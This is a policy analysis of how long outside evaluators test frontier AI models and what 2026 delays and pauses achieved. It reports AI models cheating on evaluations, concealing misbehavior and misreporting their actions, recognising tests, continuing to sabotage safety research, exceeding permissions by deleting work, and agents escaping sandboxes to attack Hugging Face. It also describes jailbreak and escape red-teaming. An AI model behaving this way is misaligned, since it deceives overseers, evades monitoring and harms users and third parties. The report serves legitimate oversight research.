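The severity of the possible problem made the biggest difference. When it went from negligible to high, o3's inspection rate rose from 15% to 89%. The stated probability of a problem mattered surprisingly little. Raising it from 10% to 70% increased inspection by 14 percentage points for GPT-5.5, 21 for Sonnet and 13 for o3, while Opus read nearly everything regardless. If every problem in a report meant a failed launch, reading it would be worth 15 points at a probability of 10% and 105 points at 70%,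 so a model maximizing its expected score would spend 60 points to read it only in the second case. The models almost always said they were weighing costs and benefits, but their choices didn't follow the arithmetic closely.

In a follow-up with 50 scenarios, all four models always looked when there was no penalty for looking. With a 60-point penalty, Opus looked 72% of the time, GPT-5.5 33%, Sonnet 32% and o3 18%. A compulsory wait might remove much of that penalty, for the same reason it makes the Larkspur engineer's worry easier to raise. Tafveez imposed the penalty in points instead of days, so this is an inference from the experiment and not one of its results.

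The benefit could disappear if bad news can extend the wait. When o3 was told that any problem found would have to be fixed, and that this might delay or cancel the project, it looked at free evidence only 40% of the time. When it was told only that problems would have to be fixed, it looked 86% of the time. GPT-5.5 and Opus always looked in both cases.

When the evidence was expensive, the same duty had the opposite effect on some models, raising inspection rates from 33% to about 50% for GPT-5.5 and from 72% to over 90% for Opus. Tafveez suggests that mentioning obligations may make inspection seem routine instead of optional. The description of the evidence also mattered, at least in close cases. Tafveez took scenarios in which a model had skipped a vague offer of "prior records and background materials" and mentioned a specific report instead. Between 48% and 80% of these decisions changed,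 depending on the model, although the prompt gave no new information about the danger. A rule requiring testers to read the incident log may therefore achieve more than one giving them another week for "review".

When the models found a serious problem, they halted the launch in 88% to 100% of cases, so they were more likely to go wrong by not looking than by ignoring what they found. But the points were imaginary, and every prompt told the model that there might be something to read. In Larkspur's case, nobody would have told the evaluators to check whether Heron had switched off a logging program on day 11.

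## What AI evaluators found with more or less time

Outside evaluators usually test a frontier model once, in the time its developer allows, so nobody knows what they would have found with another month. But they record how long they had, what they couldn't finish, and sometimes how many hours they needed to find a particular problem. These records are the closest thing available to a measured detection rate.

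### Six months, then a few days, then about two weeks

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that testers had six months to evaluate GPT-4 but only days to evaluate OpenAI's new model o3. People involved in the testing described it as less thorough and short of resources, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. OpenAI responded that automated tests had made the work more efficient.

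The fall was probably smaller than those two figures suggest. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts for GPT-4 about seven months before the launch, but it never disclosed how long they had access. For o3, OpenAI said METR's work took 15 days, while METR said it took three weeks. These details come from miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list of publicly disclosed testing times. An AI model did the research for the list and miclchen only spot-checked it, so individual entries could be wrong. The list also leaves out developers that disclose nothing.

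The table gives the main entries, with METR's own figure for Claude Opus 5.5 added at the end.

| Model and release date | Outside evaluator | Time |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days or three weeks |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks of work, access four weeks before release |
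| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | CAISI | One week |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI | One week |
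| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio, for biological risks | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | METR | 10 working days |

Since the complaints about o3, evaluators' access periods have not returned to their earlier length, though they have not shrunk drastically either. All of them are shorter than the 30 days of voluntary access in Trump's executive order. Only METR's access to GPT-5 lasted about as long as the 20 working days that the EU's Code of Practice and AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations, treat as a normal minimum for serious work.

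A developer also needs time to act on problems that evaluators find. METR stopped testing o1-preview three days before its release, and sent OpenAI preliminary results on GPT-5 six days before that model's release. If either evaluation had found something alarming, OpenAI would have had less than a week to understand the problem, fix it and test the fix.

### What the evaluators left undone

Apollo Research received a first version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and a second two days later, and Anthropic launched the model on 5 February. Apollo declined to give a formal assessment because the experiments it wanted would have taken too long to develop. More time would have helped Apollo mainly by letting it build new tests.

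METR (2026) describes its ten-day evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 as preliminary. It used five tasks, including a contest to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget. According to Diario TI's *Anthropic presenta Claude Opus 5.5*, METR found a moderate improvement over Claude Fable 5.1 and thought the model was unlikely to fully automate AI research. METR didn't assess the model's alignment, meaning whether it reliably pursues what its developer intends.

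METR also didn't assess alignment in GPT-5, with four weeks' access, or in GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with two, so lack of time can't be the whole explanation. In the Codex-Max report, METR says that judging whether a model might sabotage its own developer may require much deeper collaboration with the company. Instead it relied on written assurances from OpenAI, for instance that training had put no direct pressure on the model to hide bad intentions in its written reasoning. METR didn't verify these assurances, and it couldn't have done so by running tasks for another two weeks.

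While testing GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, METR (2026) wanted to know whether training was teaching models to behave well or only to avoid getting caught. It concluded that this is "impossible to validate in a traditional pre-deployment evaluation paradigm" because an evaluator would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

METR got something closer to that access during its work inside Anthropic from August to October 2026. It scheduled the assessment by calendar date instead of around a launch, so it had months to examine how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The extra time and access still didn't settle the question. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible readings, and that researchers at both organisations remained quite uncertain about how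 to combine it. Anthropic made redactions to avoid helping other AI developers, so outsiders have to take METR's conclusions largely on trust.

Evaluators are also scarce. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reported that METR had about 35 employees in September 2026, and that its chief executive, Beth Barnes, said it had raised plenty of money but couldn't hire enough researchers. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists only two reports on individual models for 2026, on GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. If a law gave outsiders 60 days with every frontier model, METR would still have only about 35 employees to do the work.

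### Hours needed to defeat a safeguard

Safeguards provide the best measure of how quickly testers find flaws, because testers record how long they take to get past them. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, looks for universal jailbreaks, which are attacks that make a model comply with a wide range of requests it should refuse. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares two leading models released six months apart. An expert got past the first model's safeguards against biological misuse in 10 minutes, using a publicly known weakness. Getting past the second model's safeguards took more than seven hours and required a new attack.

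That is a fortyfold improvement, but it still fits into one working day. If testers take about a day on average to find a defect, the testing formula gives a best wait of five to seven days, using the same costs as in the earlier examples. AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested, so what happens after testers find one matters more to a regulator than whether they will.

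AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied. The Decoder reported that OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem stopped AISI from checking how well the last version held up. The security company Penligent, summarising OpenAI's safety documents, writes that AISI defeated GPT-5.6's safeguards in every testing round before launch, sometimes within hours, and expected further testing to find similar attacks.

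These cases suggest that a waiting period could be used to test repairs, rather than to allow time for finding flaws that are slow to emerge. The wait could begin when the developer declares its repairs finished and last long enough for the same testers to attack the repaired version, which would often take only a few days. If the testers broke it again, the developer would have to make more repairs and submit to another round of testing. After several rounds, a regulator would at least know whether attacks were getting harder to find.

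The time needed to defeat a model's safeguards varies so much between companies that no plausible waiting period could make up the difference. AISI found that one recent frontier model took about ten times as much expert effort to defeat as another. Within a single model, safeguards took five hours to defeat for biological requests and ten minutes for other malicious requests. AISI concluded that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much work the developer puts into them, and found almost no correlation between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack.

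A later comparison, which measured money instead of hours, supports the same conclusion. In July 2026, the safety research organisation FAR.AI tested four leading models and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably defeat each one. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the estimates differed more than a hundredfold. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack in the study, with no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000. Testers would learn most of what they needed about the weakest models on the first day, and a developer that cared could have learned it before any waiting period began.

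Calendar days are also a poor measure of effort. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes two teams of outside testers who attacked the model's safeguards against hacking. Trajectory Labs spent roughly 100 hours and completed one of the forbidden tasks, using a method that Anthropic doesn't expect to work on other tasks. 10a Labs spent about 16 hours and completed none. If a general attack takes a skilled person 40 hours to find on average, and the chance of finding it stays the same from hour to hour, a 16-hour test would miss it 67% of the time and a 100-hour test 8% of the time. One person would need two and a half weeks to work 100 hours, but ten people could do it in little more than a day.

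### What a better set-up finds

An evaluator can also get a very different result from the same model by changing the test. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of software task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled human would need. METR estimated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes. The estimate rose to 3 hours 28 minutes when METR left out seven tasks it had found faulty, and was 3 hours 50 minutes when it counted the model's cheating as success. With OpenAI's own Codex software around the model instead of METR's, the estimate fell below one hour, though METR couldn't run that comparison on exactly the same tasks.

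Letting the model work longer made less difference. METR allowed it 32 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt, the largest budget METR had ever used, but saw only modest gains after 5 million.

After a model's release, outsiders often keep improving its scaffold, the software that lets it use tools and split a job into steps. On a standard set of programming problems, AISI found that the best outside scaffolds beat a simple one by almost 40% at the widest gap, in late 2024. A newly released model with a simple scaffold usually did no better than the previous generation with the best one. An evaluator who has only a week with a simple scaffold may therefore understate what users will get from the model a few months later, although AISI's more recent results show the gap narrowing.

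For the strongest models, METR's main difficulty is that it is running out of hard tasks. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, with a plausible range from 5 to 66. GPT-5.6 Sol was harder to measure because it cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its standard software. It sometimes extracted hidden information about the expected answers from the test environment. Its time horizon is about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success. If METR discards those attempts, the estimate is 71 hours, with a range from 13 to 11,400.

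METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement. Repeating the same tasks for another month would barely narrow the range, because much of the uncertainty comes from which tasks are in the set. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's update from November, that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

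AISI has the same problem with hacking tests. It spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, a simulated company network that was its hardest test so far. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in just over five hours without human help, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*. AISI described the results as "a floor, not a ceiling". AISI needed the five months before testing could begin, so a waiting period that starts when training ends comes too late to provide them.

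### How far machines can shorten the work

OpenAI argued in 2025 that automation makes up for shorter testing, and that argument is stronger now. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the company used more than 700,000 hours of computing, measured in the output of a standard AI chip, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. That would take 1,000 chips about a month, or 10,000 chips about three days. Anthropic's automated audit of Claude Opus 5 ran about 3,200 investigations, in which one AI system played out scenarios with the model and another judged its behavior. A company with enough chips can fit either effort into a 14-day period.

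Machines can run an evaluation thousands of times over a weekend, but people still have to come up with it and work out what the results mean. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reported that in METR's latest work, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the results useful.

A better tester can also find problems that a weaker one would miss no matter how long it searched. Several generations of frontier models had already helped harden the Firefox browser when OpenAI's researchers tried GPT-6 Cyber on it in 2026. They found 81 previously unknown flaws that Mozilla, Firefox's maker, rated high severity, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026). Firefox is not an AI model, but safety testers who rely on AI tools face the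 same limit. If testers find no problems during a waiting period, a regulator should ask which tools they used, and might want the tests repeated when stronger tools become available.

### Problems that need length, company or memory

Some behavior takes too long to develop to appear in a short test. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol was more likely than its predecessor to take actions in coding work that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to. In one case, a user had authorised it to delete three named virtual machines. The model couldn't find them, picked three others without asking, and deleted work in progress. OpenAI suspects that the model's greater persistence is partly the cause, especially at the settings where it thinks longest, and says that such actions remain rare. It advises users to supervise the model, particularly on long jobs.

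Groups of agents are also harder to evaluate. In an incident that METR investigated with Redwood Research, another safety organisation, OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated environment and found an unauthorised way to communicate with one another. Over several days they attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and hundreds of agents eventually joined in. Testing one agent for an afternoon couldn't have shown this, and an evaluator would need to run many copies for days.

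Developers have started to lengthen their tests. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) says that the company's tests now include longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents, but that they still have limits.

The best-known defect that testers missed appeared in ordinary conversation. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and users soon complained that it flattered them absurdly and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. It said the update had done well in its standard tests and that a small number of users had seemed to like it in a trial. A few expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for flattery before release, and it later noted that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations sometimes made the problem worse.

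Waiting longer with the same tests would almost certainly not have revealed the model's flattery. Extending the small trial might even have strengthened the case for release, because flattery pleases people and OpenAI was measuring whether they were pleased. Public use exposed the problem because thousands of people compared notes and complained. But expert testers had noticed something that made them uneasy before the launch, and a wait might have helped if it had given someone the time and the duty to follow up. A test for flattery would have taken days to write once someone thought the problem was serious enough.

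OpenAI has since found a way to learn some of what public use would reveal without releasing the model. It takes past ChatGPT conversations from users who allow this, has the new model write a new last reply, and uses an automated grader to count the bad replies. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the method predicted, for example, that about 8.6 in every 100,000 replies would break the rules on harassment. To check the method, OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's conversations and compared the predictions with what GPT-5.5 had done. The predictions were typically off by a factor of 1.2 for forbidden content and 1.5 for behavior such as deception.

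With a grader for flattery, a replay like this would probably have caught the GPT-4o problem in a few days. It would be worse at catching problems that build up gradually, because the new model writes only the final reply and an older model wrote everything before it. OpenAI also searched the replayed conversations for new kinds of misbehavior and found none, but a grader built around known problems is most likely to overlook new ones.

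### Testing the model that people will use

Each of these results applies to a particular version of a model, often not the one customers get. In 2025, a former OpenAI employee called it bad practice to test intermediate versions and publish the results as if they described the final one. OpenAI replied that the versions were nearly identical.

Evaluators still test early versions of models before release. METR tested an earlier version of GPT-4.5, SecureBio tested two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5, and AISI examined early versions of Claude Opus 5. Anthropic is open about this and says that its safeguards generally work the same way across versions. That may well be true of safeguards that run as separate programs alongside the model, but it is harder to assume about the model's own behavior, because developers use the last weeks of training to change it.

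Testing early versions gives evaluators more time and the developer a chance to act on what they find. The sensible arrangement is to test early and then repeat the most important tests on the final version. With automated tests, the second round takes little work and might last only a few days. A rule that starts the waiting period when the developer files the fingerprint of the weights would leave time for this second round. Today it can happen after the release. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the group assessed the model's safeguards against biological misuse only after the model's limited release had begun.

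Evaluators can also learn more from access to the final version than from extra days with an early one. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR the final version, a second version without some of the usual restrictions, the model's raw written reasoning, and information about incidents inside the company. METR learned from this that the model cheated and sometimes concealed its misbehavior. It couldn't have learned about the internal incidents just by chatting with the model, however long it had.

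Models can change soon after release. OpenAI published its main safety document for GPT-5.6 in July 2026, and by August it had prepared another for updated versions of two of the models. If a rule exempted every such update from a new waiting period, a company could release a harmless version and change it afterwards.

### When the model recognises the test

Even with longer tests, better tools and the right version, evaluators have to assume that a model behaves in a test as it does elsewhere. AISI checked how easily Claude models can tell tests from real use by showing them pairs of transcripts, one from real use and one an imitation, and asking which was real. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

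| Model | Correct identifications |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 84% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 86% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 88% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 95% |

Opus 5 mentioned unprompted that it might be in a test in only 9.8% of one set of trials and 2.8% of another. AISI credits these low rates mainly to new methods for making its scenarios realistic. Evaluators can therefore make progress on this problem through months of research on better scenarios, but not through extra days with a finished model.

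AISI also tested whether models placed partway through sabotaging safety research would continue. Opus 5 did so in 2 of 1,482 trials, and Mythos 5 in 13.6%. Opus 5 was also the best at spotting imitations, but the two results may be unrelated, since Mythos 5 was second best at spotting them and behaved worst by a wide margin. AISI says it can't be confident that Opus 5's good results reflect how the model behaves in real use, because models may act on a suspicion that they are being tested without mentioning it.

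AISI has also looked for deliberate underperformance of the kind Apollo Research saw in its tests. In 2025 it searched more than 2,700 transcripts of its past tests and found none in which a model wrote that it intended to underperform, although a few models noticed they were being tested and acted differently. By the rule of three, this puts the rate in tests like these below about 0.1%, but only for models that write their intentions down. AISI's methods for detecting hidden underperformance worked less well on a larger model doing a complicated task than on small models doing simple tasks.

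Evaluators rely heavily on reading the reasoning that models write before they answer, so it matters whether a model can control what it writes there. OpenAI measures this by giving a model instructions about the form of its reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. GPT-5.6 Sol followed them in 1.3% of reasoning texts about 5,000 tokens long, compared with 0.4% for GPT-5.5. The rate is still low, and OpenAI is investigating why it rose.

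METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open cheating somewhat reassuring, because a company that notices such crude misbehavior would probably notice worse. METR might worry more about a later model that seems much better behaved, because training may have taught it to avoid detection. On that view, a waiting period in which evaluators find no misbehavior could be a bad sign, and a longer one would not help them tell whether the model behaves well or hides its misbehavior.

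One way around the problem is to monitor the model during real work. While Anthropic's staff used Opus 5 before its release, the company's monitoring occasionally caught the model trying to get around safety filters or network restrictions, in fewer than 1 in 10,000 monitored responses. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, an evaluator would need about 30,000 responses for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. A company whose staff use the model all day can collect that many quickly, but outside testers with a few days of access usually can't. A waiting period that also blocked internal use would prevent the company from collecting this evidence.

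## Frontier models that were held back in 2026

Between April and November 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government delayed or withdrew several frontier models, and OpenAI twice stopped training new ones. No law set a minimum wait. The companies or the government chose each delay, usually after seeing something alarming, so the cases resemble what a regulator might do under a flexible rule more than Anthropic's 14-day trial. They still show what people did with the time and how much of that they were willing to make public.

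### Claude Mythos and the head start for defenders

On 7 April, Anthropic (2026) introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic did not release the model to the public, but shared it through a programme called Project Glasswing, whose first members included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation.

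Anthropic made this decision itself and set no end date. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, explains that no company, Anthropic included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model. A general release would follow once Anthropic had much stronger safeguards. In the meantime, the partners could repair their software before attackers got a similar model, the kind of head start that Landolt and colleagues modelled.

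By 22 May, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 in an earlier version.

Repairs went much more slowly in open-source software, which often depends on volunteers. Anthropic ran Mythos on more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the model rated 6,202 of the flaws it found as high or critical severity. Outside security firms, and occasionally Anthropic's own staff, checked 1,752 of these. About 91% were real, but only 62% were as serious as the model had estimated. At that rate, the 6,202 would include nearly 3,900 serious flaws. Anthropic had reported 530 to the projects' maintainers and knew of 75 repairs.

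Forty-five days after the announcement, maintainers had repaired 75 serious flaws, about 14% of those they knew about and about 2% of the likely total. At that pace, repairing the likely total would take more than six years. The real pace should be faster, because Anthropic expected many more repairs within the 90 days it normally allows before publishing a flaw, and some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it. But several maintainers had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they couldn't keep up, and Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws.

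Volunteers' speed would therefore have limited how much a longer wait helped these projects. Companies fixing their own code moved faster, using Claude Opus 4.7, a model already on sale, to repair more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic later expanded the programme and began shifting its help from finding flaws to fixing them, which probably did more for the slowest projects than extra weeks of secrecy would have.

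By 12 June, about two months after announcing Mythos, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public with new safeguards against hacking. It had been scanning open-source code with Mythos for some time before the announcement, so its own head start was longer than two months.

The counts of flaws and repairs cover only what defenders did with the delay, so they can't establish what attackers would have done without it. To find that out, someone would have to record attacks that failed because a partner had already repaired the flaw. Outsiders also can't check most of the individual findings yet, because publishing an unrepaired flaw would help attackers.

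### Nineteen days without Fable 5

The next delay began after release. At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received an order from the US government barring any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 or the more powerful Mythos 5. The company's only quick way to comply was to switch both models off for every customer, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

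The letter gave no details of the security concern. According to RANE (2026), a risk-analysis firm, the order reportedly followed a report from Amazon about a jailbreak that gave access to Mythos 5, and the White House worried that China might use it. Anthropic understood the concern to be about Fable 5. It had seen a demonstration in which someone asked the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic said the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak.

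If Anthropic is right that attackers had gained nothing they couldn't get elsewhere, the shutdown didn't help answer any useful question. But Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, and officials may have had evidence that they didn't share. To check the claim, an outsider would need to see the demonstration and run it on several models, which would take an afternoon. Before the launch, government testers, AISI and private firms had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic had told people to expect a narrow success like this one.

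According to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, Anthropic restored customers' access to Fable 5 on 1 July. De Mooy (2026) points out in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI* that the government had published neither its criteria for the shutdown nor a route to reinstatement. Hospitals, banks and universities that relied on the models could not predict when access would return.

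Anthropic objected to the procedure as much as the finding. It repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe models under a law with clear and fair rules, but said this order didn't meet that standard. Letting officials stop a model first and explain later could be sensible in an emergency, but unless they do explain, other developers can't learn what to avoid.

### Thirteen days for GPT-5.6

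While Fable 5 was unavailable, the government asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (Stan, 2026) reported that the request came out of talks with two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy. Sam Altman told employees that the government would approve access "customer by customer". This was the first time an American administration had asked a company to restrict a model before its launch.

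The preview of GPT-5.6 began on 26 June with around 20 companies (Axios, *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*, 2026), and OpenAI released the model broadly on 9 July (Axios, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*, 2026). OpenAI agreed to the request, but wrote when the preview started that this kind of government access process shouldn't become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from users.

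Officials cited the general risk of hacking but did not publish a specific question that 13 days of limited access would answer. The administration was still building its framework for testing models under Executive Order 14409. De Mooy notes that nobody had defined when the period started, what would justify extending it, or what would happen when it ended. A few days after President Trump signed the order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models.

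Some useful work happened in the meantime. OpenAI said it would keep testing during the preview, and SecureBio assessed the model's safeguards against biological misuse after the preview began. OpenAI could have arranged both without the government's request. Showing that the delay mattered would require identifying a problem that the 20 companies or the officials found, and a change that OpenAI made because of it before 9 July.

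### Harm from models that nobody could buy

The limits on GPT-5.6 controlled what customers could do with it, but in July OpenAI disclosed that the model had caused harm during the company's own testing. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* traces the attack on Hugging Face to a hacking test that OpenAI gave to a stronger, unreleased model and to versions of GPT-5.6 Sol without the usual guardrails. The agents broke into a Hugging Face database that held the answers to the test. OpenAI has since deactivated the stronger model, according to Fortune (2026).

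A longer wait before public release would have made no difference to Hugging Face. Customers had a better-guarded version of Sol than OpenAI's testers did. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that, judging by tests the company ran afterwards, the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the incident. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) admits that before July the company didn't monitor all the training and test runs in which models could use tools, and concentrated on those it considered riskiest.

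Another incident shows that banning internal use can prevent leaks but also keep a company from discovering how its model fails. OpenAI had let some employees use a model built for long tasks. According to Transformer, the model ignored an instruction to keep its test results private and posted them publicly on GitHub, a website for sharing code. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that this limited use revealed kinds of failure that tests before deployment had missed. OpenAI suspended access, built new tests from what it had seen, and later let employees use the model again.

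Transformer estimates that OpenAI told the public about the GitHub incident at least ten weeks after it happened. A 60-day waiting period that began on the day of the incident would have ended before that disclosure.

State laws add little here. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to report on the risks of internal use every three months or on another reasonable schedule. But the reports go privately to a state office, where one adviser reviews them, and the law sets no minimum standard for safety measures. According to Transformer, OpenAI might not have had to report the Hugging Face incident under the wording of the state laws. Illinois will require outside audits from January 2028, but only of whether a company follows its own plan.

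### Twenty-seven days for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI responded to the Hugging Face incident by pausing reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened its research systems. On 7 August, it decided that its next model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety policy, and it slowed the model's development. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no frontier company had previously slowed development of its own model because of its hacking ability. Nobody ordered the delay, and OpenAI told the White House about it voluntarily.

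This delay was meant to settle whether Astra was Critical. A model is Critical if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person's help. Astra scored 100% on a public test of exploiting known flaws, but it might have seen some of them in training. So OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, and Astra again did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol. Experts also tested it on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it broke the protections of both. OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical.

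It was harder to judge whether the safeguards were good enough for such a model. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI also recreated the conditions of the Hugging Face incident, with traps that would tempt a model to attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its task. Sol fell for the traps in 56% of tests and Astra in none.

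The second result is less reassuring than it looks, because a model could avoid a trap either by respecting its limits or by recognising the test. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi describes GPT-6 Astra as already highly aware of being tested, sometimes without mentioning it.

OpenAI also tightened security. It estimates that monitoring now uses about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. Staff are supposed to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert about it is a false alarm. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, when it had met the new requirements.

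According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company summarised its work on 1 September and released GPT-6 Astra two days later. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated the day of release, includes sections on evaluations by AISI and Apollo Research. Outsiders could therefore read a lot about this delay, but almost all of it was published too late for them to object before the release.

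Readers still can't tell how much the 27 days improved Astra. OpenAI's summary compares Astra only with Sol, an older model, and the company credits Astra's better behavior to work that began with pre-training, long before August. If OpenAI had published results for Astra as it stood on 7 August, readers could have separated the effect of the delay from that of the company's earlier work.

### Eleven days in September

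In September, a research model at OpenAI used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. 鲍, relaying OpenAI's account, writes in *开发者大会前夜，OpenAI取消原定发布的GPT-6.1 Astra* that an agent reached a public chatbot outside the company and that new monitoring detected this within 15 minutes. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", without giving a date. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, dates the decision to 25 September, hours after OpenAI disclosed separate incidents involving federal websites.

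ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports OpenAI's later account that the pause lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October. By that account, it would have begun around 20 September and may have been nearly half over before the public heard of it.

OpenAI used the time to have teams of its own AI agents attack its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in how OpenAI had set up some of its services. Agents used these to escape their test environments, move between systems and reach the internet. They also found ways to communicate with agents they were supposed to be isolated from. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses before it resumed training. It found no route to the internet that agents could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors.

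One of these flaws was in Brotli, a data-compression tool that popular web software uses. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that attackers could have used the flaw to run their own programs on affected systems. Brotli's developers had fixed the cause in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but they didn't release a new version until they heard from OpenAI.

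Of all the delays, this one comes closest to a successful test period. Testers checked whether agents could get out and found that they could, and OpenAI made repairs before continuing. The delay lasted only 11 days because AI agents did much of the searching. That is shorter than Anthropic's 14 days, although OpenAI was testing its own security and had no fixed date to aim for.

OpenAI spent its two-week pause after the Hugging Face incident strengthening its research environments and testing them with attacks. Within about two months, in September, a model escaped anyway. Some of the weaknesses may have been new, since the company was rebuilding its systems, but the pause clearly didn't remove every escape route. Its benefit was probably better monitoring, since OpenAI noticed the September escape in minutes, while the attack on Hugging Face had gone on for days.

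Outsiders got the results on 23 October, three weeks after training resumed. The day before, METR and Redwood Research had published weaknesses they had found in their own earlier review, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had repaired every weakness that affected its products' safeguards, but METR and Redwood hadn't verified the repairs.

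### GPT-6.1 Astra, the model that OpenAI kept back

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had cancelled the release, and Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* summarised the reasons. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor. It sometimes failed to report accurately what it had or hadn't done, went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and tried to use outside tools when that could be unsafe. OpenAI treated the cancellation as separate from the September training pause, which concerned other models.

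The test results changed the decision, which makes this the clearest example of safety information among the cases. But OpenAI would have run those tests anyway. No waiting period was in force, and the company had a launch date a few weeks away and a developer conference the next day.

ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, on the trade-off between keeping a model within its permissions and keeping it from lazily giving up on difficult tasks. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy but worse at staying within bounds. Training against laziness may have made the model more likely to exceed its permissions, and more days of testing wouldn't have fixed that. OpenAI said it would train the same base model further for later releases and look into whether its training was rewarding the right behavior.

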